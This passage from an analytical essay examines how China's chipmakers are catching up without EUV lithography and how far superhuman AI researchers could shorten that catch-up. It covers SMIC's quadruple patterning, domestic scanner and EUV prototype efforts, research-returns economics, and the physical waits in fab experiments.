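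Talent's contribution is hard to separate from that of other advantages because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had most of the same ones. All three licensed foreign technology and bought foreign tools. South Korea and Taiwan also brought home engineers with foreign experience. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology. They also think it mattered that all three countries were American allies during the Cold War, when American firms were willing to share. If every country that caught up had licences, tools, money and good engineers, their successes alone cannot show how far extra talent would make up for missing licences or tools.

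This comparison omits failed entrants, which makes catching up look easier than it is. Malaysia, for example, had been assembling chips for American companies since the early 1970s, and its government later bought a Silicon Valley chip company and helped to set up two fabs and a wafer laboratory. By 2001 both the wafer laboratory and the company's own laboratory had closed. In 2007 one of the fabs was still using 4-inch wafers, and Malaysia's assembly plants imported nearly all their wafers, Rasiah and colleagues report.

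Experienced firms fail too. More than a dozen companies made DRAMs in 1991, and only four large ones were left by 2012, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Architecture innovation in the DRAM industry*. One of the four, Elpida, had taken over the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, and was itself bought by Micron in 2013.

Suppose, for example, that ten countries try the same strategy, three catch up after eight years, and the other seven give up. A study of only the three winners would find that catching up takes eight years, but a country about to try would have only a 30% chance of succeeding. Much better researchers could shorten the eight years, raise the 30%, or both. The Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese records cannot show which, because all three countries succeeded.

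## China's catch-up without the best tools

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all caught up using licences and machines from the countries ahead of them. China is the closest test of what a follower can do with money and talent when the leaders refuse to sell their best machines. Fabs in China spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, and Chinese firms have hired hundreds of engineers from foreign rivals. But ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. China is an imperfect test of what superior intelligence could do, because its engineers are not far better than TSMC's or ASML's, and because for years it could buy almost every other tool.

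### Printing a layer several times

TechInsights' *SEMICON West. SMIC's 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics* reports that SMIC was working on a 7nm process in 2018 and 2019. By 2022, SMIC was shipping chips made on it, about four years after TSMC. The first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process, which SMIC could make because it had the same kind of machine. TSMC had built up 7nm production with ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner, which Chinese firms could still import in September 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. SMIC's first 7nm chips therefore show how fast a good follower can repeat a known process with the leader's tools. The lack of EUV mattered at the next step, when TSMC began to use it for the finest layers.

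SMIC faces the same limit that Intel did at 10nm, a pitch of about 76nm from one immersion exposure. On SMIC's N+3 process, the fins that form the transistors are about 32nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner worked out from the spacing of the fins that SMIC uses a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. The scanner prints ridges 128nm apart, which is easy for it.
2. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film.
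3. An etching machine clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the ridges. The fab then removes the ridges. Two thin lines now stand where each ridge stood, and the lines are 64nm apart.
4. The fab treats these lines as new ridges and repeats steps 2 and 3, which leaves lines 32nm apart.
5. The scanner prints further patterns that tell the fab where to cut the lines.

Quadruple patterning needs more than one exposure because of step 5. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred, who analyzes SMIC's patents, calculates that one layer can need up to five reticles, including those for the first pattern and the cuts.

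The method also turns small errors into larger ones. If a fab wants 16nm lines and gaps but prints the first ridges 2nm too wide, the gaps come out at 14, 16 and 18nm even when every later step is perfect, so some are an eighth too narrow. Engineers can correct this by measuring wafers and adjusting the machines, work that SMIC's experienced recruits know how to do.

### What the extra steps cost

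In 2016 ASML compared two ways of making a 7nm chip, one with 54 immersion exposures and the other with nine EUV exposures and 19 immersion ones. ASML said the EUV route would cut the cost of a wafer by 12%, raise yield by 9% and bring the chip to market six months sooner, according to a summary of its slides on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines at the time, but fewer exposures should raise yield. If each exposure, with its etching and deposition, left 99.5% of the chips working, 76% would still work after 54 exposures and 87% after 28.

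Extra exposures also use up scanner time. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's 7nm process took more than 60 exposures per wafer and that each scanner could do about 165 exposures an hour. Fifteen scanners running without a break could process about 30,000 wafers a month (15 × 165 × 720 hours ÷ 60). If using EUV machines cut the immersion exposures to 19 per wafer, the same fifteen scanners could process about three times as many wafers.

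Doing without EUV would raise the cost of each wafer only modestly. SemiAnalysis estimated that it would raise lithography costs at 5nm by 55% to 60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the process cost, so the whole wafer would cost nearly a fifth more.

Chips lost to defects can cost far more than that. Chinese contacts told SemiAnalysis that SMIC's 7nm process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice as many as TSMC's N5 and N6. In the yield formula, doubling TSMC's defects lowers the yield of a 1 cm² phone chip only from 93% to 87%, but it lowers the yield of an 8 cm² AI chip from 57% to 33%, so each good AI chip costs 1.75 times as much. The 0.14 figure is hearsay from 2023, and Epoch AI's assumption about Huawei's newer phone chips implies nearly twice as many defects. TSMC also has much more experience, so EUV explains only part of the difference.

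SemiAnalysis predicted in 2023 that, if the rules did not change, SMIC would have a true 5nm-class chip in 2025 or 2026, made with a process that could pack more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process, which arrived in late 2025, falls short of that density. But the rules did change, because the Netherlands also restricted some of the better DUV machines, so N+3 is not a fair test of the prediction.

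Multiple patterning has not reached its physical limit. Arnold, an ASML engineer, says quadruple patterning can make lines as narrow as 10nm, but warns that the added cost and time threaten the economic case for going smaller. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* suggests that SMIC might reach 3nm this way, because a government that wants the chips for national security may accept the losses. Know-how and money have therefore largely made up for the missing machine in making phone chips, but have done so for large AI chips only at a high cost.

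### A home-made immersion scanner

All of SMIC's advanced chips so far depend on foreign scanners already in China, and a bill before the US Congress would stop the scanners' makers from servicing them. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, attributes SMIC's 7nm chips to stockpiled ASML machines rather than Chinese tools. A Chinese immersion scanner would therefore remove a large risk even if it were no better than an old ASML model.

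In September 2025, SMIC began testing a scanner codenamed Mount Everest, built by the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. The Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. By that measure, China's best scanner was 17 years behind, while SMIC's chips were only three to five years behind TSMC's.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) named it as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, China's older scanner maker. Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's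 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

ASML installs roughly 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, so five is about 4% of its output. But if all five were used for advanced chips, they could support about 10,000 7nm wafers a month, using SemiAnalysis's figures of 165 exposures an hour and 60 exposures a wafer. Twenty-five could support about 50,000, compared with SMIC's total capacity of about 60,000 at 7nm and below. However, no one has published the Chinese machine's speed or how accurately it lines up one pattern with the next. Multiple patterning needs very accurate alignment, so a scanner that prints 28nm chips well might still give poor yields at 7nm.

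Many of the scanners' parts come from Japan, and late deliveries limited production to about five machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The plan to build 20 assumes Chinese parts makers that do not yet exist. The scanners also need photoresist, and *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion kind. A foreign government could cut off the supply of either the parts or the photoresist.

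SMEE's record is also a reason for caution. In 2023 it announced a scanner for 28nm chips, but no fab has put one into use. Its most advanced product on sale is a 90nm-class dry scanner.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's EUV project is much more ambitious and further from use. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory finished in early 2025. The team first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. They then enlarged the prototype to get more power, and it now fills almost a whole factory floor. The prototype makes EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had not made a working chip.

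The project relies heavily on former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired and born in China, who reverse-engineered and rebuilt the machines' design. People close to the project said it would have been nearly impossible without them. One recruit got a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised old ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. China's wider drive to recruit chip experts abroad offered bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Its recruits included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose new team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from EUV and DUV machines while cameras film their desks.

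The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

Optics are holding the prototype back most. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and each takes months to make. The Chinese team has struggled to get anything comparable, so it salvages parts from old ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries, and reportedly uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. A research institute in Changchun has brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

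The recruits helped most with what they already knew, such as how ASML's machine fits together. They have helped less with the mirrors, which ASML itself buys from another company. A superior intelligence without the recruits' knowledge could still learn a good deal from the salvaged parts.

The light source is easier to compare because its power is a single number:

| EUV light source | Power |
|---|---|
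| ASML's first prototype, 2006 | About 8 watts |
| Langdao Silex, shown in October 2026 | Over 15 watts |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 watts |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 watts |
| ASML's current production machines | About 600 watts |

The first figure comes from *EUV* (Benschop, 2010), a talk by the engineer who started ASML's EUV programme. That prototype could print only four wafers an hour. It made its light with an electrical discharge, but ASML later chose a laser-driven source, so the source power was back at one watt in 2010.

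The power of a source depends partly on its conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. Lin's team has reached 3.42%, and a commercial machine needs about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware. A source at 3.42% needs a laser 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same light as one at 5.5%. ASML faced the same choice between better efficiency and more laser power in 2010, and Benschop strongly preferred better efficiency. Better researchers could probably help raise the efficiency, since the problem is largely plasma physics and simulation can narrow down the options.

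The newest entrant, Langdao Silex, is a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports the company's claims that 90% of the source's parts are Chinese and that it needs three to five years to reach the market. The company's product page describes a low-power source that can run for more than 100 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). A fab needs a source to run almost continuously for months, and the light source is only one part of a scanner. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, the South Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho says a Korean firm could make a similar announcement about its own EUV source, which is for inspection equipment. Experts in the same article doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

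### How long ASML took

ASML's progress gives a rough idea of what remains to be done after a prototype works. Most of the ASML dates here come from *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's website.

| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1997 | About 2019, when China began its recruitment drive abroad |
| Prototype | 2006 | Early 2025 |
| First test chips | 2008 | 2028 is the target, 2030 more likely |
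| First pre-production machine at a chipmaker | 2010 | |
| First production machine | 2013 | |
| First product on sale with EUV-made chips | 2019 | |

Reuters gives 2001 as the year of ASML's first working prototype, but Hofman says ASML only assigned a small team to build one that year. ASML announced the shipment of its first two full-field machines in August 2006 (ASML press release, 2006). 2006 is the better date to compare with Shenzhen.

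China appears to have reached a prototype in about six years, compared with nine for ASML. Its goal for 2028 is to make a working chip with the prototype, which is closer to what ASML's customers did in 2008 than to volume production. ASML needed 13 years to get from its prototype to a product on sale. At that pace, a Chinese prototype finished in early 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2038, or in 2031 if China needed only half the time.

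China has good reasons to expect to be faster than ASML was. It knows the technology works, which many physicists doubted in the 1980s and 1990s. It can also see which options ASML chose, such as tin droplets and a wavelength of 13.5nm, and avoid the alternatives ASML tried. The 2001 team had modest resources, and ASML had about 1,000 people working on EUV by 2010, whereas Tom's Hardware puts the Chinese effort at more than 3,000 researchers. ASML's customers did not agree to fund its research until 2012, and ASML did not buy Cymer, the American company developing its light source, until 2013. A government that pays for everything at once could save some of those years.

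Other parts of the 13 years are harder to skip. ASML's first two machines were so slow that customers had exposed only about 3,000 wafers on them by early 2010, which left few chances to find out what was wrong. In tests of the next model, one module averaged only five hours between interruptions. After the machines worked, chipmakers still needed one or two generations of chips to learn how to use them. They had to improve the reticles, the photoresist and the design software together, because a change in one affected the others. Hofman quotes Benschop describing this as a constant process of feedback. This stage is evidence against premise 2, although better researchers would still learn more from each round.

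ASML also had a partner, Zeiss, that solved the optics early. ASML had expected optics to be the hardest problem, but the light source became the bottleneck instead. China has no equivalent partner and has more trouble with the optics, so its timetable depends on them.

Benschop once forecast that EUV would be in volume production in 2006, but it reached that stage 13 years late. He knew more about the project than almost anyone, so his error is a reason to doubt precise dates for China's EUV project, including 2028 and 2030.

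### Which reports to trust

Chinese organisations often have reasons to announce progress early. CSIS notes that local governments, universities and firms compete for recognition and money from Beijing, and that Chinese claims of 5nm capability have circulated for years and proved false. In Jo's article, Ahn suggests that announcements may also be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Publicity is a less likely motive for the Shenzhen project, which the government kept secret. Foreign companies also have a stake in how China's progress is perceived. In April 2025, a few months after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said that China would need many years to develop EUV.

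| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| SMIC makes 7nm-class chips as dense as TSMC's N6 | Solid. Ahmad and Wagner measured the chips |
| SMIC has tested a Chinese immersion scanner | The Financial Times reported it. SMIC has not confirmed it |
| Aishengna is making immersion scanners | The Information had two unnamed sources, and the report in The Standard had one. No one has shown a machine in public |
| The Shenzhen prototype makes EUV light | Reuters had two unnamed sources. The government did not comment |
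| Langdao's source exceeds 15 watts | The company's own figure. EconoTimes could not establish that the model on show was the one on the product page |
| The prototype uses an intercepted Cymer light source | Separate, unconfirmed reports |
| Huawei would start EUV trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026 | A rumour in Chinese media that no primary source ever confirmed |

The most reliable claims are about chips that anyone can buy and cut open. But if Aishengna's scanners work, SMIC could use them for years before outsiders found out, because you can't tell from a finished chip who made the machine that printed it.

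### Why etching moved faster than printing

Chinese toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. China's semiconductor industry association estimates how much of Chinese fabs' equipment buying in 2025 went to domestic suppliers, in figures that Tom's Hardware reports:

| Type of tool | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
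| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| All equipment | 35%, up from about 10% three years earlier |

These are shares of purchases, so they don't show that Chinese etchers can do the hardest steps in a 5nm process. Still, Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sold 4.5 times as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020, and ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025.

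Export controls cannot be the main reason China has progressed faster on some chip-making tools than on others. If being cut off were enough to make a country build its own tools, China should have progressed fastest in lithography, where it has been cut off longest and its government has tried hardest.

A better explanation is that makers of etching and deposition tools can practise on easier work. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2023 that most of the tools a fab needs for 7nm and even 5nm also work at 28nm. A company such as Naura can therefore sell to many ordinary fabs, fix the faults they report, and move up to harder steps with much of the same machine. A scanner maker has to change the light source and the optics to print much finer features in one exposure, so SMEE's experience with 90nm machines helped less when it tried to build an immersion scanner.

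Multiple patterning probably helped too. It replaces a single difficult exposure with several rounds of deposition and etching, so SMIC's costly workaround for its lack of EUV increased demand for deposition and etching tools from Chinese makers such as Naura.

Finally, a scanner needs parts that few companies in the world can make, and one bad part can spoil the whole machine. A country with money and engineers can set up new suppliers, but each one still has to learn to make its part. In March 2026, the heads of Naura and several other leading Chinese chip companies, together with a co-founder of SMIC, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and urged it to consolidate.

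In etching and deposition, China mostly lacked practice, which its large home market provided. In lithography, it lacks mirrors, precision parts and the companies that make them. Superior researchers could improve the light source and might find a better way to polish a mirror, but they would still have to wait months for each new set of mirrors before they could test it.

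## What research effort buys, and what it cannot hurry

Chip researchers decide what to try, then wait weeks or months for a result from a wafer, a machine or a supplier. Superior intelligence shortens the thinking between waits. How many years it saves depends on how much progress extra thinking produces and how long the waits last. Economists have studied how much progress research effort produces, and chips are one of their best-known examples.

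### Returns to research

Economists relate the speed of progress to the effort behind it with an equation called the ideas production function. A common version is:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of some technology, measured for example by the density of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, A is the level the technology has already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves.

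Moore's law is the observation that the density of chips doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing firms' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the 18-fold rise includes money for machines and test wafers as well as salaries. An AI system that did the thinking of 18 times as many people would not supply those machines and wafers.

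Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* criticizes the result. It points out that after 25 doublings chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds far more than the first one did, and it calls it odd to expect that step to take the same number of people. The objection is to the word "harder" and doesn't change the count of researchers. If effort rose 18-fold over the 25 doublings, each doubling took about 12% more effort than the one before.

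A five-year gap is about two and a half doublings, and the research effort needed would rise by about a third over that time. A follower with far better researchers could easily handle that increase, and it would be repeating steps the leader has already shown to work. The leader has to keep adding researchers just to hold its speed, which slightly supports premise 4, that the leader won't pull away.

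The exponent λ matters more to a follower. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when research effort rises and nothing else changes.

| Research effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2 times as fast | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 25 | 6.3 |

The history of Moore's law is not enough to determine which column is right. Research effort and chip density rose together, so a low λ with a low β fits the record as well as a high λ with a high β.

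λ is probably below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, as American chipmakers probably did before they formed Sematech. Researchers also wait for each other's results and queue for the same machines. Copies of one AI system could share every result immediately, which would remove most of the duplication, but they would still have to queue for the machines.

### Better researchers and more researchers

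Doubling the number of ordinary researchers doubles the number of experiments they propose, but better researchers need fewer experiments because they propose better ones. This difference is large for a fab, because experiments are slow compared with thinking.

Suppose a fault in a new process has 1,000 equally likely causes, only one of them real. An ordinary team whose tests each rule out a tenth of the remaining causes needs 66 tests to find it, while a team whose tests each rule out half needs 10. Even a superior intelligence could not count on finding it in fewer than 10 yes-or-no tests, because no such test is certain to rule out more than half of the remaining causes.

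However, if the researchers understood the physics well enough to rule out 990 causes before testing any wafers, they could settle the rest with four tests.

They could also run the ten tests together, so that the search takes one pass through the fab instead of ten. The team numbers the suspect steps in binary, and each test changes every step whose number has a 1 in a particular position. The ten results, read in order as binary digits, give the number of the faulty step. This works only if there is a single cause, the changes do not disturb each other and the wafers are otherwise identical. Real faults rarely meet all these conditions, but Samsung saved time in a similar way by investigating five likely problem areas at once.

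*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that this kind of choice will become the main problem in research once reasoning is abundant. Scientists and their AI systems would have to decide which simulation or experiment to run next, judging each by its plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty the result would remove.

### Minimum physical times

Some waits would remain however well the researchers chose:

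- A wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab and may go through up to 1,400 steps. Assembly, testing and packaging can add another six weeks, according to Supplyframe, an electronics supply-chain company. EMSNow's *Semiconductor Shortage Highlights Need to Strengthen U.S. Chip Manufacturing, Research* likewise gives lead times of up to 26 weeks as normal for a finished chip.
- An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, according to an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. Customers wait 12 to 18 months after ordering one.
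- A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the American industry's trade body.
- The usual reliability test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Chips wear out with age, and the reliability test has to reveal years of wear in weeks. Chipmakers do this by running the chips hot, usually at 125°C, because heat speeds up most of the processes that damage them. The Arrhenius equation gives the size of the effect:

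AF = e^((Ea / k) × (1/T1 − 1/T2))

AF is the factor by which ageing speeds up. Ea is the energy needed to start the damage, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T1 and T2 are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin. With an Ea of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, and normal use at 55°C, AF is about 78. Six weeks of testing then simulate about nine years of use. A hotter test would finish sooner, but it could break chips in ways that never happen in normal use.

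These waits limit how many rounds of trial and error fit into a year. The next table assumes that researchers spend an illustrative four weeks thinking between trials, and then that AI cuts this to a tenth. Seventeen weeks is the middle of Supplyframe's range.

| Type of trial | Physical time | Rounds a year with 4 weeks of thinking | Rounds a year with thinking 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
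| Finished, packaged chip | 26 weeks | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Complete wafer | 17 weeks | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| One tenth of the process | 1.7 weeks | 9 | 25 |
| Simulation | 1 day | 13 | 96 |

Faster thinking allows only about 20% more rounds when trials use complete wafers, nearly three times as many when the trial covers a tenth of the process, and more than seven times as many with simulation. The gain therefore depends heavily on how much research a fab can do without sending wafers through the whole line.

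The Samsung engineer says that leading fabs have historically needed one to two years of such work to bring a new process to good yields. At 17 weeks a round, that allows only three to six complete rounds in sequence. Researchers who halved the number of rounds would save six months to a year.

#### How fabs get round the limit

Much of a wafer's time in the fab is spent waiting for a free machine. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is u / (1 − u) times the length of one job, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 95% the wait is 19 jobs, and at 80% it is four. Real fabs schedule their work better than the model assumes, but waits still rise sharply as machines near full use. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported utilisation above 95% during the chip shortage, when test wafers would have competed with ones that customers were waiting for. A follower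 with a patient government could get results sooner by keeping a development fab half empty, though it would be paying for idle machines.

Fabs also start new batches before the old ones finish. A fab that starts one batch a week runs 52 experiments a year, but what engineers can learn only from finished wafers still takes 17 weeks to reach the next design. They can learn some things sooner by inspecting wafers along the way. They can also test a few steps in isolation, as in the third row of the table, but then they miss problems caused by interactions between distant steps. The Samsung engineer warns that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day.

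Simulation offers the largest saving. Chip engineers already use software called TCAD, which models how a transistor forms and behaves. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) reviews work in which researchers trained AI models on simulated devices to infer a device's defects from its electrical behaviour. Simulated examples replaced many physical ones, and the models needed little or no expert knowledge. But models can only learn from simulation about defects that somebody knew how to simulate. Engineers would have to find an unexpected chemical residue on a real wafer, for example, before they could simulate its effects.

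Better simulators would move more research into the last row of the table, and building them is largely intellectual work. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) gives a rough timetable: reference tests for physical accuracy in 2026 and 2027, simulators that AI models can train against directly by 2030, and after that, general models trained on text, chip layouts and simulations. The paper predicts that these general models will need more data and computing power than any single laboratory or fab could supply, so companies would probably have to pool their data. A follower subject to export controls would have trouble joining such a group. A superior intelligence could shorten the software timetable, but it could not make TSMC share its measurements.

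### What AI does in chip research in 2026

AI helps most with circuit design, because a computer can check much of the work. Synopsys reports that AI made one of its workflows, which turns a specification into checked design code, up to 50 times as fast. Cadence reports productivity gains from its ChipStack product on selected early design tasks. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against adding up such figures. The companies sell the tools, they measured different tasks against different baselines, and none of the figures measures the time to deliver a finished chip.

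Wang also explains why a faster start may not shorten a project. An AI system can propose designs faster than the simulation computers or the engineers can check them. A one-line change to a signal that reaches much of the chip can alter the timing almost everywhere, so the team must repeat checks it has already done. Using a second AI system as the checker is only a limited help, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

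In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects got a working chip from their first production run, and 75% were behind schedule. A toolmaker sponsored the survey and respondents reported on themselves, but the figures suggest that better thinking could save physical time by preventing failed runs. If AI checking raised first-run success from 14% to 50%, an additional 36% of all projects would avoid a second run. At 26 weeks a run, the average project would save about nine weeks, plus the time for the redesign. That is more than the earlier table shows it would gain from thinking ten times as fast between runs.

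Much ordinary chip work can also be automated. According to *Academia x Industry* (2026), research students complain that making a test chip is mostly engineering, such as layout, verification and getting software tools to work together, with little research. The paper describes an opportunity for AI to take over more of the engineering, but only if supervised by people who know how the tools work and where they fail. China has many such people, so this is one of the easier gains for it to make.

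Computing the patterns for reticles is harder. Light bends around small features, so a reticle that copies the desired pattern prints a distorted one, and engineers have to calculate a shape that corrects for this. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization* (2025) tested an AI method with the optics built in. On a difficult pattern for a 3nm-class transistor, the printed edges missed their targets by 16.8nm, about the width of the finest lines on SMIC's best process. The method was trained for only 500 rounds, so a longer run might do somewhat better, but the paper attributes the error mainly to the optics, because the pattern was finer than the light could resolve. Better calculation cannot avoid that limit, which is given by the Rayleigh criterion.

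In yield analysis, AI systems search inspection images and sensor records for what went wrong. The Samsung engineer, who works on this, thinks it is one of the areas where AI could help most, because it can prevent the loss of many wafers, but gives no measured gain. SMIC and CXMT would probably benefit more than Samsung, since they have more failures to explain.

### Where the bottleneck has moved

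Scientists in other fields describe the same pattern. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

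Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five.

Several things limit what the survey can show about chips. Google, which sells AI, employs many of the survey's researchers. Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many enthusiastic users. The responses are also impressions, not measurements of finished research. The answers are still useful, because a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate the problem of untested ideas.

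OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a similar limit on how people use AI in *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but neither is what delays a fab. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Liao and colleagues caution, however, that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain slow.

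The backlog is not inevitable. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove this bottleneck. Mathematics has moved quickly because computers can check proofs, and they can check much of chip design too. Developing a production process is more like biology, but fabs have an advantage over most biology laboratories because their machines already run automatically and they record a great deal of data about every wafer.

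### Two forecasts

The Samsung engineer has estimated how fast the world's chip-making capacity would grow if AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed. The industry group SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips, those at 7nm and below, to grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks such AI would raise that to between 16.8% and 18.2% a year over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. After three years, the world would have only 8% to 11% more advanced capacity than it would have had without the AI.

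The engineer thinks AI could design fabs, plan construction, train technicians and do some engineering work 100 to 1,000 times as fast, but that other steps would still be slow. ASML's suppliers cannot expand quickly. Engineers must still run wafers through the fab to find out why they fail, concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment needs weeks or months of test running. Humanoid robots would change little, in the engineer's view, because advanced fabs are already automated except for maintenance and repair, and people can learn that work in two months to two years. The engineer calls the figure of 20% to 30% extra growth ultimately a guess.

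Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill are much more optimistic about speed in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves something that then produces more or better AI:

- software: AI finds better algorithms and ways of training models
- chip technology: AI does the research that people now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each chip does more
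- chip production: AI and robots build more fabs, tools and chips

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the software loop to have the shortest delays, because a better algorithm needs no new hardware. Chip technology takes longer because a fab must make the improved chips before anyone can use them. Chip production takes longest because it requires new factories and machines. On the figures above, a new design takes about half a year to become a finished chip, and a new fab takes about two years to start producing chips. They accept that the two hardware loops would therefore start slowly. But each round of better or more plentiful chips would run more AI, which would speed up the next round, so progress could eventually become very fast.

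The two forecasts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. A fab started on the day the new AI arrived would only just be opening at the end of the engineer's two to three years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill could accept the engineer's numbers for that period and still expect rapid growth afterwards. The two sides disagree more about whether physical steps would keep taking as long as they do now. The engineer mostly treats those times as fixed, while a chip production loop could speed up only if AI and robots also cut the time it takes to build fabs and tools.

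The engineer says some evidence would count against the forecast, for example if ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity for its standard EUV machines at around 65 and plans 30% more in 2027. A further 30% is possible in 2028, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. That would make about 110 machines, well short of 200, but still a large increase driven by strong demand, without any superhuman engineers. Part of the limit on EUV machines has evidently been how many customers were willing to order.

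The other tests are a simulator that can predict yield without real wafers, a way to harden concrete in hours, and a new printing method that replaces EUV. A good enough simulator would matter most to a follower, because it would remove the need for many trial wafers and require no new machines.

Also, the engineer's estimate of 20% to 30% faster growth is for the world industry as a whole, which already knows how to make its chips. A company that is behind has more to gain from knowledge. For example, matching SK Hynix's yield would nearly triple CXMT's output of good HBM chips. But CXMT would need many rounds of trial wafers to get there, and each complete round takes about four months.

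## An estimate of the years saved

Physical steps such as those four-month rounds limit how much time faster thinking can save. Suppose a follower with its present staff would need ten years to catch up. On the assumptions below, researchers who thought ten times as fast would cut that to between 3.7 and 6.4 years. If they also needed only half as many physical trials, the time would fall to between 2.2 and 3.4 years. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantity they depend on most.

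The round figure of ten years has some support. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws mostly on private conversations, reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up with American chip production.

### The formula

Divide the ten years into two parts. Physical work, such as wafer runs, construction, machine deliveries and reliability tests, takes a share f of the time. Thinking takes the rest. If the new researchers think s times as fast and the physical work takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

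speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors when part of it has to run on a single processor.

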